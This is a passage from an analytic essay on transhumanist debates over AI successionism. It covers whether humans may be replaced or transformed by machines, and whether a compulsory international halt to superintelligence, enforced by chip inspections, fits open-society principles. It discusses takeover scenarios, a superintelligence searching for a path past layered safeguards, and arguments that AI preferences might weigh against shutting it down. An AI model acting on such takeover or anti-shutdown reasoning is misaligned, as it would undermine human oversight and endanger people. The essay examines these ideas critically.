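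Replacement is harder to exclude from the movement's own definition of a posthuman. A draft *FAQ* of July 1998 defines one as "a human successor that has been transformed and augmented" until it is no longer merely human, but the next sentence allows that posthumans "could be completely synthetic". The two sentences are in tension, because an AI built from scratch was never a human who could be transformed. Bostrom's official 2003 version is clearer and counts "completely synthetic artificial intelligences" as possible posthumans, alongside uploads and augmented people. A rival definition on the wiki site Fandom avoids the problem by requiring a posthuman, or some of its direct ancestors, to have been human.

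So an accelerationist can fairly say that the movement's official guide counted some machines as posthuman. But the guide classified beings by what they can do, and did not recommend that any of them replace the others.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose 1988 book *Mind Children* influenced the early movement, did most to blur the distinction between transforming humans and replacing them. He called intelligent machines humanity's children. In an interview excerpted in Elon University's *Superhumanism*, he said robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. He expected robots to match human intelligence by 2040 and then displace humans as the dominant form of life.

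The comparison with children is comforting because parents usually choose to have children, live alongside them for decades and die of unrelated causes. A takeover that killed the older generation would have none of these features. Moravec added that robots were much more likely than biological children to resurrect us, but this reassurance assumes that we would have died.

### What a worthy successor would need

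Safety advocates who object to machines replacing humanity argue that it would be a loss if the successors, however powerful, had no experiences or cared about nothing worthwhile. They rarely object to the successors being made of silicon.

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who shares their worry about AI, tells two stories to show how much depends on the successor. In the optimistic one, AIs are like smarter people, live in peace with humans for a while and then set off with the cyborgs to colonise the galaxy. They make art that humans could not understand, argue about politics and remember their human ancestors fondly. In the pessimistic one, an unconscious machine turns the galaxy into paper clips and destroys all records of humanity because they contain useful atoms. Alexander expects something in between by default. He could accept some versions of that but considers others catastrophic.

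He hopes that people who welcome AI successors are thinking about whether the machines would be conscious, and whether they would be distinct individuals or something closer to a hive mind. Science might survive in almost any successor, because even an AI that only made paper clips would find physics useful, but music might vanish if it is a by-product of how human brains happen to work.

Alexander is most confident in his claim that humans and AI won't merge by default. Surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants this. Chess is a closer parallel. For about ten years after a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period for cyborgs to end before the technology for merging exists.

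If he is right, More's "posthuman synthesis" will not happen in time to matter, and humans will face AI as a separate kind of being. But the chess example only shows that a merged being would lose a contest with a pure machine. Someone who merges with a computer to avoid dying of old age may not care about winning contests, just as people already get pacemakers to stay alive and cochlear implants to hear. Merged people would still need the stronger machines to leave them alone.

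### Would unconscious minds lose out?

In the Notes, Verdon and bayeslord tell readers not to fear "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, which are clever but feel nothing, because they would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" against conscious ones. They appear to reason that consciousness emerges once intelligence passes a certain threshold, so the most capable minds will be conscious and will win the competition for resources.

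At least this shows that Verdon and bayeslord care whether the future contains any experience. Their critics sometimes write as if they did not.

The Notes offer no evidence for the threshold, though, and neither does functionalism, which many transhumanists accept. Functionalism does support the hope that an upload would be conscious, since an upload copies the organisation of a conscious brain. But an AI trained from scratch might reach the same answers through a very different organisation, and functionalism does not guarantee in general that such a system would be conscious. Alexander points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, which existing AIs lack. He thinks consciousness might be a basic feature of information processing or might occur in only a tiny share of useful designs.

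Suppose consciousness does bring an advantage. Selection would still need time and surviving competitors. Let *R* be the resources that conscious minds control divided by those that unconscious minds control, and let *s* be the difference between their growth rates. Then after *t* years

*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × e^(*st*).

If conscious minds start with a millionth of what unconscious minds have, and grow faster by 0.1% a year, they need about 13,800 years to catch up. If the first superintelligence is unconscious and destroys every conscious rival, *R*(0) is zero and *R* stays at zero. Verdon could reply that the unconscious machine would become conscious as it improved itself. He may be right, but his argument would then depend entirely on the proposed threshold instead of on evolution.

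The argument also addresses only half of the safety advocates' objection. A conscious mind may still be miserable, or may care only about accumulating energy. Selection favours whatever spreads, and has produced tapeworms as well as people, so it doesn't guarantee minds that are happy or have better goals.

The Notes also argue from evolution that higher intelligence would never have emerged if every species among our ancestors had feared "evolutionary forks" from itself. But an ancestral species could split into two branches without either wiping out the other, so one can favour forks and still want the human branch to continue.

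### The successionists' best answer

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, according to the Business Insider report in Alexander's essay. Musk replied that he was "pro-human". Their disagreement about AI reportedly ended their friendship.

Page compared a preference for humans to racism. The comparison has some force against a person who would ignore a conscious machine's suffering just because it was a machine, but much less against a person who does not want to be killed. Alexander imagines that scientists detect a fleet of conscious aliens, more advanced than we are, coming to exterminate humanity and take Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would side with the humans, and adds that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe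 them out.

Alexander treats the question as one of rights to life, liberty and property, which an AI could also invoke. *Why I am not a successionist* relies on loyalty instead. Its writer prefers family members to strangers with similar qualities, and would not sterilise or kill them to replace them with smarter, kinder people. Most readers will recognise the feeling, but loyalty is a weaker general principle than rights, because people have also used loyalty to their own kind to excuse treating outsiders badly.

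Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* summarises an October 2025 article on technologists who, like Page, think biological consciousness is worth no more than the digital kind. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, by Sigal Samuel in Vox, describes an invitation-only symposium that successionists held in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take over. When one speaker suggested that AI could remain just a tool, the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

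Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped to found reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), makes the most careful case. He set it out in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single human view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
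4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans. His conclusion therefore covers transformation as well as replacement. He also admits that some possible outcomes are bad.

The four steps are a forecast, and a person could accept all of them and still dread the result. Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming it. He thinks people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that building one would be a triumph of that effort. He regards the shift from living things that reproduce without understanding how they work to minds that design other minds as one of the great stages of the universe. He says it is "our choice" whether to see the machines as our offspring or as strangers. *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, recommends meeting them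 with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also argues that keeping powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical.

Patel accepted the four steps but thought kinship settled very little. He said that Nazis were human too, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand it power. Sutton replied that most people have never had much say over atom bombs or governments, so they have little control to lose. This is one of his better points, but rulers have always needed other people to grow food, fight and pay taxes. That need has given ordinary people some protection, which they would lose if machines could do all the work.

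Patel suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children, by teaching them honesty and integrity without planning their lives. Sutton doubted that people could agree on universal values, but added that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

That condition brings him much closer to his critics. Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force. They disagree mainly about whether such AIs will appear without a great deal of deliberate work. Alexander thinks they will not. Sutton's forecast gives no reason to expect them, because beings that gain power through superior intelligence have no obvious need to ask permission.

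Some people suspect that successionism appeals to its supporters more because it comforts them than because of the arguments for it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that ideas spread when they relieve a widely felt tension, whether or not they are true. People who build a technology they believe could end humanity have an obvious tension of this kind, and calling the machines worthy heirs would help relieve it. This explanation is plausible, but it could apply just as well to safety researchers who feel better for believing that alignment is solvable, so Sutton's argument still has to be judged on its reasoning.

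### Musk's post of October 2026

In 2014 Musk wrote "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" and called the prospect increasingly probable, according to the quotations site Quotewise. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could* (2026) said this recast his old warning, and that he still had concerns about AI safety.

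Torres collected reactions to Musk's post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and said that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally shown his real aim. Dean Ball of OpenAI read the post as a claim that people were building a successor species, and asked Marc Andreessen and others whether they agreed. Ball added that Musk had recently suggested that AI models might matter morally for their own sake.

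The metaphor supports the grim reading, because a bootloader has no further job once it has started the main system. In 2014 Musk hoped that humanity was not "just" a bootloader, and the 2026 post omits "just". But the post is a single sentence about what would count as success, and it does not mention what should happen to people afterwards. They might travel with the machines or stay comfortably at home. Musk, who called himself pro-human in 2015, now sounds much closer to Page, though one sentence does not prove that he has changed sides.

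### Torres's objection to the word

Torres thinks that criticizing only "successionism" is too lenient on most of Silicon Valley. In an article published the day after Musk's post, Torres distinguished two ways our species could lose its place. Successionists would build new minds that displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Many others, including safety advocates, want posthumans who are transformed versions of themselves. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist", though the second may sincerely oppose the first.

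The distinction is useful, and some people clearly want transformation rather than replacement. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated at length before saying yes, then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. This is an ordinary transhumanist hope, and the people who hold it expect to live through the change.

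Torres is also right that leading safety advocates do not want humans in their present form to stay in charge forever. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker in October 2026, Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI for good would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres quotes one reader who was shocked by how many AI safety people preferred to hand power to a benevolent AI. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky asking whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. Because Yudkowsky was asking a question, the quote is weak evidence that he wants biological humans gone.

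The weakest step in the argument is the one from transformation to extinction. Torres concedes that a person could want posthumans to exist without wanting them to replace anyone, and calls this the "coexistence view". But Torres considers it totally implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted.

In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026), an astronomer who defends transhumanism, argues that new forms of life do not have to eliminate old ones. Bacteria flourished after more complex cells evolved, and birds and lizards survived the rise of mammals. He says that most living transhumanists consider the extinction of ordinary humanity neither necessary nor desirable. His examples refute the claim that replacement must happen, but they are less reassuring about whether it will. Bacteria live in ways that larger organisms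 cannot, whereas a superintelligence could use anything humans use. Several other human species existed when *Homo sapiens* appeared, and all are now extinct.

Resources need not decide the matter either. Earth catches less than a billionth of the sun's light, so a civilisation that used the whole solar system could leave the planet to ordinary humans and lose almost nothing. Posthumans who cared even slightly about those humans would do so, but posthumans who didn't care about them at all might take Earth's share too. Torres's prediction therefore depends on what posthumans would value, which safety advocates hope to influence.

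Biological humans could also disappear without anyone dying, if every person freely chose to become posthuman. Torres would count that as extinction, but most transhumanists would say that everyone had survived.

### A woman who uploads and a mind from a laboratory

Suppose surgeons replace the neurons of a seventy-year-old woman named Clara one by one over ten years, as in More's example, until nothing biological is left. She stays awake throughout and keeps her memories and personality. Meanwhile, a company trains a new mind using only data and computing power. Suppose also that both are conscious and would treat others well.

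The table shows how several of the views in this dispute would classify them.

| View | What makes an heir | Clara | The company's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom on uploading, 1998 | Preserving a person's memories, values, attitudes and emotions | Yes, she is the same person | No, there was no earlier person to preserve |
| Fandom's definition | A human past, plus capacities far beyond human ones | Yes, once her abilities are great enough | No |
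| Bostrom's FAQ, 2003 | Capacities far beyond human ones | Only if she gains such capacities | Yes, if it has them |
| Moravec's mind children | Continuing what humans began | Yes | Yes |
| The e/acc Notes | Helping intelligence to spread and capture energy | Yes, but with no special standing | Yes, and the better heir if it spreads faster |
| Alexander | A mind worth having, which does not take over by force | Yes | Yes, as described |
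| Torres | Nobody should supersede our species | No, if her kind displaces ordinary humans | No, for the same reason |

The two definitions Bostrom used within five years give opposite answers. Clara may be no cleverer after her operation than before, so by the FAQ's test she might need further improvements to qualify, while a sufficiently intelligent machine would qualify immediately. By the test of identity, Clara would qualify because she survives the operation, and the machine would not because it is not the same person as any human it replaces.

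"From nothing" needs some qualification, because companies train their models on an enormous amount of human writing. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Ćirković quotes with approval, calls future AIs "literally our descendants" and argues that natural selection favours those who side with their descendants, however strange. But the company's mind carries nobody's genes. It inherits language and ideas, as a pupil does from a teacher, so biological natural selection does not favour parents who prefer it to their own children. Anyone who calls it a descendant is making the choice that Sutton described, and should defend it as a choice.

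In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that a mind hoping for immortality must "adapt constantly from the inside", whether it began as a human or an artificial creation. After a thousand years, Clara might remember nothing of her first life and share none of her old values. By then, a machine trained on her letters and diaries could resemble Clara at seventy more closely than she does. A transhumanist who cares about unbroken continuity will still side with Clara, but one who cares about the survival of human values has to worry about what uploads may become as well as what companies build.

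Neither Clara nor the machine has replaced anybody so far. Replacement begins when one kind of mind takes what the others need, and a million uploaded people who think a thousand times faster than their neighbours could do that as thoroughly as any AI. Having once been human would not give them the right to do so. More's principle of self-direction, "We decide for ourselves in what ways to change or to stay the same", protects both Clara's right to have her operation and her neighbours' right to refuse one.

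## Whether a compulsory halt to AI breaks with transhumanist principles

Yudkowsky wants governments to forbid anyone from building a superintelligence, and to use military force against a country that tries. More's Extropian Principles favour open societies in which people choose their own risks. On 9 January 2026 the two men debated the future of AI with Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. All four are veterans of the Extropians list. Vita-More, who organised the event through Humanity+, complained in her invitation, *AI and Human Change* (2025), that the public debate had narrowed to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration".

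### What the four proposed

Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about people who built AI despite an agreement not to. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an automated summary of the recording, he imagined the United States and China agreeing that nobody would build it, and North Korea then breaking the ban. In this scenario, the two powers would bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons because they feared AI more than nuclear war. Mindplex adds that he would call this a success if humanity survived, even if the strike started a conventional war.

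In April, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, Yudkowsky explained the policy more fully in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He proposes gathering the expensive chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Diplomats would warn any government that built an unmonitored data centre to shut it down, and allied countries would destroy it if the government refused. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with a nuclear weapon, but he would enforce the treaty despite that risk because he believes it would protect all life on Earth.

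He also objects to the phrase "bombing datacenters", which critics often attribute to him. He wrote in *Time* in 2023 that allies should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". An airstrike is a kind of bombing, but he wants people to distinguish a state that enforces a treaty after a warning from a man with a truck bomb, who would turn the public against the cause and leave every other data centre running.

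More replied in the debate that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI development, and that such a regime would be an existential threat to human freedom. According to Stellar Moments, he also found Yudkowsky's scenarios compelling as stories but not as proof, and asked why many AIs with different training would all turn against people. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to people, would treat them much as an AI with a single objective would.

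Sandberg favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards, an approach that safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model because every slice has holes but the holes seldom line up. If each of three independent layers stops 90% of dangerous events, only one in a thousand gets through. But a superintelligence that wanted to get through would search for a path past all three, so the layers would not fail independently. Sandberg accepted that the safeguards would eventually fail, and thought the practical question was whether people could build enough layers. He suggested that AI might be somewhere between nuclear weapons, which need control from above, and computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep in check without such control.

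Vita-More wanted people and machines to accommodate each other. She argued that AI systems express preferences, which may be enough to give them some moral claim on us whether or not they are conscious. She also argued that humans should leave some of the gains from trade for the machines, because people stop trading with someone who keeps everything. On the website of her Human+ AI Project, she accuses Yudkowsky of "treating speculation as prediction" and says that his metaphors leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems.

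Her comparison with trade works as long as each side has something the other wants. It is less reassuring if a superintelligence could get everything it wanted without us, and it leaves open what governments should do about a company that refuses to build accommodating machines.

### Whose risk is it?

More's warning suggests a broader argument against the halt. Transhumanism requires open societies in which people are free to experiment, and a worldwide ban on superintelligence requires coercion, so nobody can support the ban and remain faithful to transhumanism.

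The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because open societies often coerce people, for example by imprisoning murderers and inspecting nuclear power stations. The argument needs a further premise, either that building a superintelligence is one of the freedoms an open society must protect, or that enforcing the ban would destroy the open society.

Yudkowsky, who calls himself an old-school "liberaltarian", answers the first version with a rule based on who is put at risk. If a product endangers only customers who know what they are buying, the matter is between them and the company. If it may harm people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws and people can choose where to live. If it "kills people standing on the other side of the planet", treaties are needed. He puts superintelligence in the last group.

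A transhumanist can accept this rule without giving up morphological freedom, since a company that builds a superintelligence is changing more than itself. But the rule sets no threshold for how large the risk must be. Pilots and chemical companies endanger strangers too, and a society that forbade every such risk would have little technology left. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that a community could prohibit a risky activity if it compensated the people disadvantaged by the prohibition. More's argument about ageing implies that, in the case of AI, those people would include patients who might have lived longer with a superintelligence's help. A government that halted AI could not give them those years, but it could owe them a much larger effort in medicine.

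A treaty on chips would also restrict uploading, one way of changing oneself, because it would need enormous computing power. Sandberg, who has long championed uploading, expects it to become more feasible as AI drives down the cost of data centres. Yudkowsky is also open to it, and told the others that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads might carefully modify one of their number, study the result and work towards solving alignment. Inspectors could allow such work in supervised data centres, but people would then need official permission for something that transhumanists have usually regarded as a personal choice.

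### Bostrom's case for a pre-emptive strike

Early transhumanists accepted that force might be needed to stop a dangerous technology. In "Existential Risks" (2002), one of the founding texts, Bostrom advised keeping pre-emptive action available as a last resort. If the world's governments failed to agree in time, he wrote, a powerful country or coalition might have to violate another country's sovereignty for the common good. His example was destructive nanotechnology against which nobody yet had a defence.

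Yudkowsky's North Korean scenario is almost the same as Bostrom's, with AI in place of nanotechnology. So the use of force against a dangerous technology, even inside a country that has not consented, appeared in transhumanist writing two decades before Yudkowsky proposed his treaty. The suspicion of coercive experts in More's Principles was the more common view among extropians, and Bostrom's paper does not show that many of them agreed with him about force. But anyone who says Yudkowsky's support for airstrikes breaks with transhumanism has to explain why Bostrom's 2002 paper does not.

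Bostrom had in mind an emergency in which the dangerous machines were nearly ready. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the research years in advance and keep it stopped, perhaps for decades. That is a much larger use of power, and Bostrom's example only partly supports it.

Other transhumanists still look for a form of control they can accept. In dw2's *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (2026), David Wood, the futurist who campaigns against ageing, asks how society can constrain people who might act destructively, "whether out of naivety or out of malice", without putting undue burdens on everyday life. In asking this, he assumes that some constraint is legitimate.

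### The black ball and the world state

Bostrom returned to the subject in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons needed no rare materials, only metal, glass and an electric current, so that anyone with a grudge could have destroyed a city.

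Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns, the world has no dependable way to solve problems that need every country's cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use almost any weapon.

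Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people so that hardly anyone has destructive motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He illustrates the policing with a system in which everyone wears a device that sends video and audio to monitoring stations. He does not recommend building this system now, and he acknowledges that surveillance and global governance could lead to tyranny. But he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false.

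Thiel quoted the four remedies in his 2023 Oxford speech as examples of the attitude he opposes. In June 2025 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that people's default answer to existential risks is one-world government, and that an Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon. In secular terms, he is predicting that frightened people will give rulers the power to prevent a catastrophe, and that the rulers will keep that power.

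Thiel accepts that technology can be dangerous, but wants people to fear a world state as well. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks already included a repressive global regime. Thiel, Bostrom and More all recognise both dangers, but they disagree about which is more likely and whether the measures needed to avoid one would bring about the other.

Yudkowsky answers this fear with the history of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building them. Governments then slowed the weapons' spread for decades without giving the International Atomic Energy Agency control over everyone's daily life. Rival powers cooperated because leaders on both sides expected to suffer in a nuclear war.

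Nuclear control shows that strict control of a technology doesn't always need a tyrant, but it is a weaker precedent for AI because it only partly succeeded. Nine countries, including North Korea, now have nuclear weapons, and the world has survived. By Yudkowsky's own account, a ban on superintelligence has to work everywhere, since a superintelligence built in a single data centre in Iceland could kill people in every other country. Governments would have to enforce the ban more completely than they controlled nuclear weapons, which could require more intrusive methods.

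### From chip inspections to house searches

How intrusive inspections would need to be under a compulsory halt depends mainly on how many people could build a superintelligence. Inspectors would have to watch a few companies if building one takes a vast data centre, but everybody if it takes only a laptop, as in Bostrom's thought experiment.

Scott Alexander argues for the first possibility in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He defends Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Unlike Yudkowsky's halt, Plan A would let AI improve gradually under a rising limit, but the two governments would still need to know where the chips were. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and the chips would eventually contain cryptographic software that let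 either country stop the chips from running.

Alexander compares these rules to American controls on drugs such as Xanax. Under those controls, factories and pharmacies must register, secure their premises and allow inspections. The system annoys doctors and patients but has not produced a police state. An advanced AI chip costs about $40,000, so people's phones and laptops would not be affected at first. He estimates that chip companies, now at about the 50th percentile of American industries for how much regulation annoys them, would move to about the 95th.

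He concedes that Plan A has other drawbacks. After 2030, it would stop large companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the production of phones and computers grew much faster than expected, governments might have to tax that production until manufacturers redesigned the chips. Although he supports the regulations, he also worries, much as More does, that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and drop those that spread it.

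Better training methods could weaken the comparison with Xanax. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If, for example, researchers cut the computing power needed for the same result by two-thirds every year, that share would fall below 0.4% after three years and below two devices in a million after ten. Sandberg raised this problem in the debate when he said that AI, unlike a uranium enrichment plant, is becoming smaller and harder to monitor. He also thought that treaties have enormous force, including the dull bureaucratic papers that outsiders don't read.

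The real decline might be slower, particularly if a halt ended most of the experiments that produce better methods. But to ensure that, enforcers would have to restrict research as well as chips, and the halt would then be open to Tom Morrow's 1998 objection to movements that ban scientific research. A short halt could perhaps avoid that objection by controlling only hardware. Yudkowsky's plan, however, needs enough time for smarter humans to solve alignment, and the longer that takes, the harder it would be to leave laboratories and homes alone.

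Yudkowsky says the force behind the treaty should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", so that a person who doesn't build an illegal data centre has nothing to fear. This is a sensible standard for a law, and it would leave most people's lives almost unchanged. One reader objected that states which suppress accountability use violence unpredictably, whatever their laws say. A treaty would also have to rely on such governments, and Yudkowsky admits that he is describing a high-functioning society, not every existing country.

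Alexander argues that if AI doesn't take over, the present race will probably end with one company or government so far ahead that ordinary people have little say in anything. Anyone who cares about open societies has to compare that danger with the danger from a treaty's inspectors. More's warning about authoritarian rule is a strong reason to limit a treaty's powers, but it does not show that refusing a treaty would preserve the freedom people have now.

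### Buterin's third path

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to avoid both an uncontrolled race and a central authority. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) answered Andreessen's manifesto by arguing that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. He depicts opponents of technology as seeing safety behind them and dystopia ahead, and accelerationists as seeing danger behind them and utopia ahead. Buterin himself sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad, and he does not expect the pursuit of profit to find the good ones automatically.

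He called his approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. People would speed up technologies that protect them without giving anyone control over everyone else, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Participants in the January debate spoke of a similar "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against AI.

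Buterin thanked both Nate Soares of MIRI and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, for comments on the essay. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) said in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that the essay combined "many ideas often thought to be in tension".

Buterin calls himself a techno-optimist and does not present d/acc as transhumanism's heir. It still has a good claim to be one if the test is fidelity to transhumanist texts, because it closely resembles the differential development that Bostrom recommended in the Transhumanist FAQ. Buterin's preference for spreading power also fits the open society that More advocated. He shares transhumanism's goal as well. In his 2023 essay, he looks forward to humans merging with machines through brain-computer interfaces, so that people would take part in superintelligence instead of becoming its pets.

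Even d/acc allows compulsion. In January 2025 Buterin suggested that governments might need a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip and stop working unless several international bodies, including one without military ties, approved it afresh every week. Owners of large data centres would have to comply. In March 2026 he opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's call to pause the construction of data centres but, as Basu (2026) reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*, still preferred such a cut. Buterin and Yudkowsky disagree less over whether force is ever legitimate than over how to divide control of it and how long to use it.

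His latest version came in a dispute with Alexander. Some people argue that employees who think their AI company is endangering the world should resign and tell the public why, a policy called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Alexander opposed it because he wanted to preserve a fallback called Plan C, in which companies that care about alignment would race ahead of the others, pause when AI became really dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe.

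In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replied that this is functionally the same as a cruder plan for American dominance, because in both, people decide they are the good guys and accelerate before the bad guys can catch up. He thinks people should act in ways that would still work well if their opponents did the same, whereas several groups following Plan C would race one another. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he proposed instead to distribute defensive AI tools widely and to develop powerful models in a "transparent sandbox". Different countries would physically hold parts of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that no organisation could easily control all of them. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds that he wants cryptographic checks and oversight across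 borders.

Alexander answered that a mutual pause, with governments taking part, was his first choice too. In the reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he compared unilateral stopping to telling good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil. Pace, who sides with Buterin on this point, preferred the example of a Mexican militia that plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that stopped the cartels would be unlikely to reward the militia.

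SURA appeals to transhumanists because a resignation coerces nobody. Even an extropian who distrusted every government could support it. But Yudkowsky's account of the industry suggests that it would achieve little by itself. He says that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the lab, its owners would replace him, and if the owners closed it, the researchers would go elsewhere. A halt that respects everyone's freedom is therefore unlikely to include everyone.

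Safety advocates can object that d/acc relies on defenders keeping up with attackers. Alexander points out that developers cannot safeguard open-weight models the way companies safeguard models they run themselves, so the open models Buterin is sympathetic to may also help attackers. Defenders against a hostile superintelligence would have to prepare for weapons they had not imagined. Better vaccines and secure software would be useful in almost any future, but they might not be enough in the one Yudkowsky expects.

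An accelerationist has a different reason to doubt d/acc. The founders of e/acc argue that nobody knows enough to steer a civilisation, but d/acc needs somebody to decide which technologies count as defensive. That decision can be hard because an AI that finds software flaws can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them. Buterin could partly answer the accelerationist objection by leaving much of the choice to many independent funders and researchers, but his emergency cut in computing power would still need a central decision.

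### If they agreed on the risk

Stellar Moments' automated summary of the January debate quotes Yudkowsky as saying, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." The wording may not be exact, but the other accounts are consistent with that view. Vita-More accuses Yudkowsky of treating a possibility as inevitable, and More doubted that today's AI would lead to superintelligence. Neither said that human extinction would be acceptable.

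Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In a February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than is typical in his field, while Verdon puts the risk near zero. The estimates are not all for the same event, since people could lose control of their future without dying, but differences in definition can't explain a gap this large.

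People who agree that AI is dangerous may still disagree about a halt because they predict different effects from it. Yudkowsky discussed AI for four hours with Mark Miller, a computer scientist at the Foresight Institute, a technology research organisation. According to the institute's description, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, the two have similar long-term goals but reach opposite conclusions. Miller thinks a pause would make it more likely that a single superintelligence dominates the world. If he is right, a treaty would help produce the concentration of power that both men want to prevent.

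Suppose people agreed on all these predictions. Let *p* be the chance of an AI catastrophe without a halt, *q* the chance with one, and *t* the chance that enforcing the halt leads to a lasting tyranny. Let *v* be how bad such a tyranny would be compared with extinction, so that *v* = 1 means equally bad. If nothing else matters, a halt is better when

*p* − *q* > *t* × *v*.

If *p* is 25%, the survey's median, and a halt would reduce it to 5% but bring a 30% chance of tyranny, then the halt is worthwhile when *v* is below about 0.67. People who accept all these probabilities can still disagree about the halt because they value freedom differently. Those who think life under a permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction should support the halt, while those who think it would be just as bad should oppose it.

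With more extreme forecasts, values matter less. If *p* is 95% and the other figures stay the same, a person would have to think tyranny three times as bad as extinction to reject the halt. If *p* is 2% and a halt would remove the risk completely, the halt would be a mistake even if tyranny were only about a fifteenth as bad as extinction. Yudkowsky can sincerely say that his quarrel with More is about facts, because on his forecast nearly any view of freedom leads to the same answer. For someone near the survey's median, the answer depends more on how they value freedom.

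The formula also applies only if it is acceptable to weigh freedom against safety. A person who held strictly to More's 1998 rejection of coercion would oppose a compulsory halt at any level of risk, unless building a superintelligence counted as an attack that others may resist. More's later exception for self-protection could cover that case, but he did not specify how probable the harm must be. Two transhumanists could therefore agree that an AI project has a 5% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether stopping it would be self-defence or tyranny.

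Vita-More's position also raises the moral question of whether AI systems have preferences that deserve weight. If they do, a treaty that shuts them down may harm them as well as the companies that own them. Someone who gave those preferences no weight could agree with all her predictions about how the machines would behave and still think that turning them off does them no harm.
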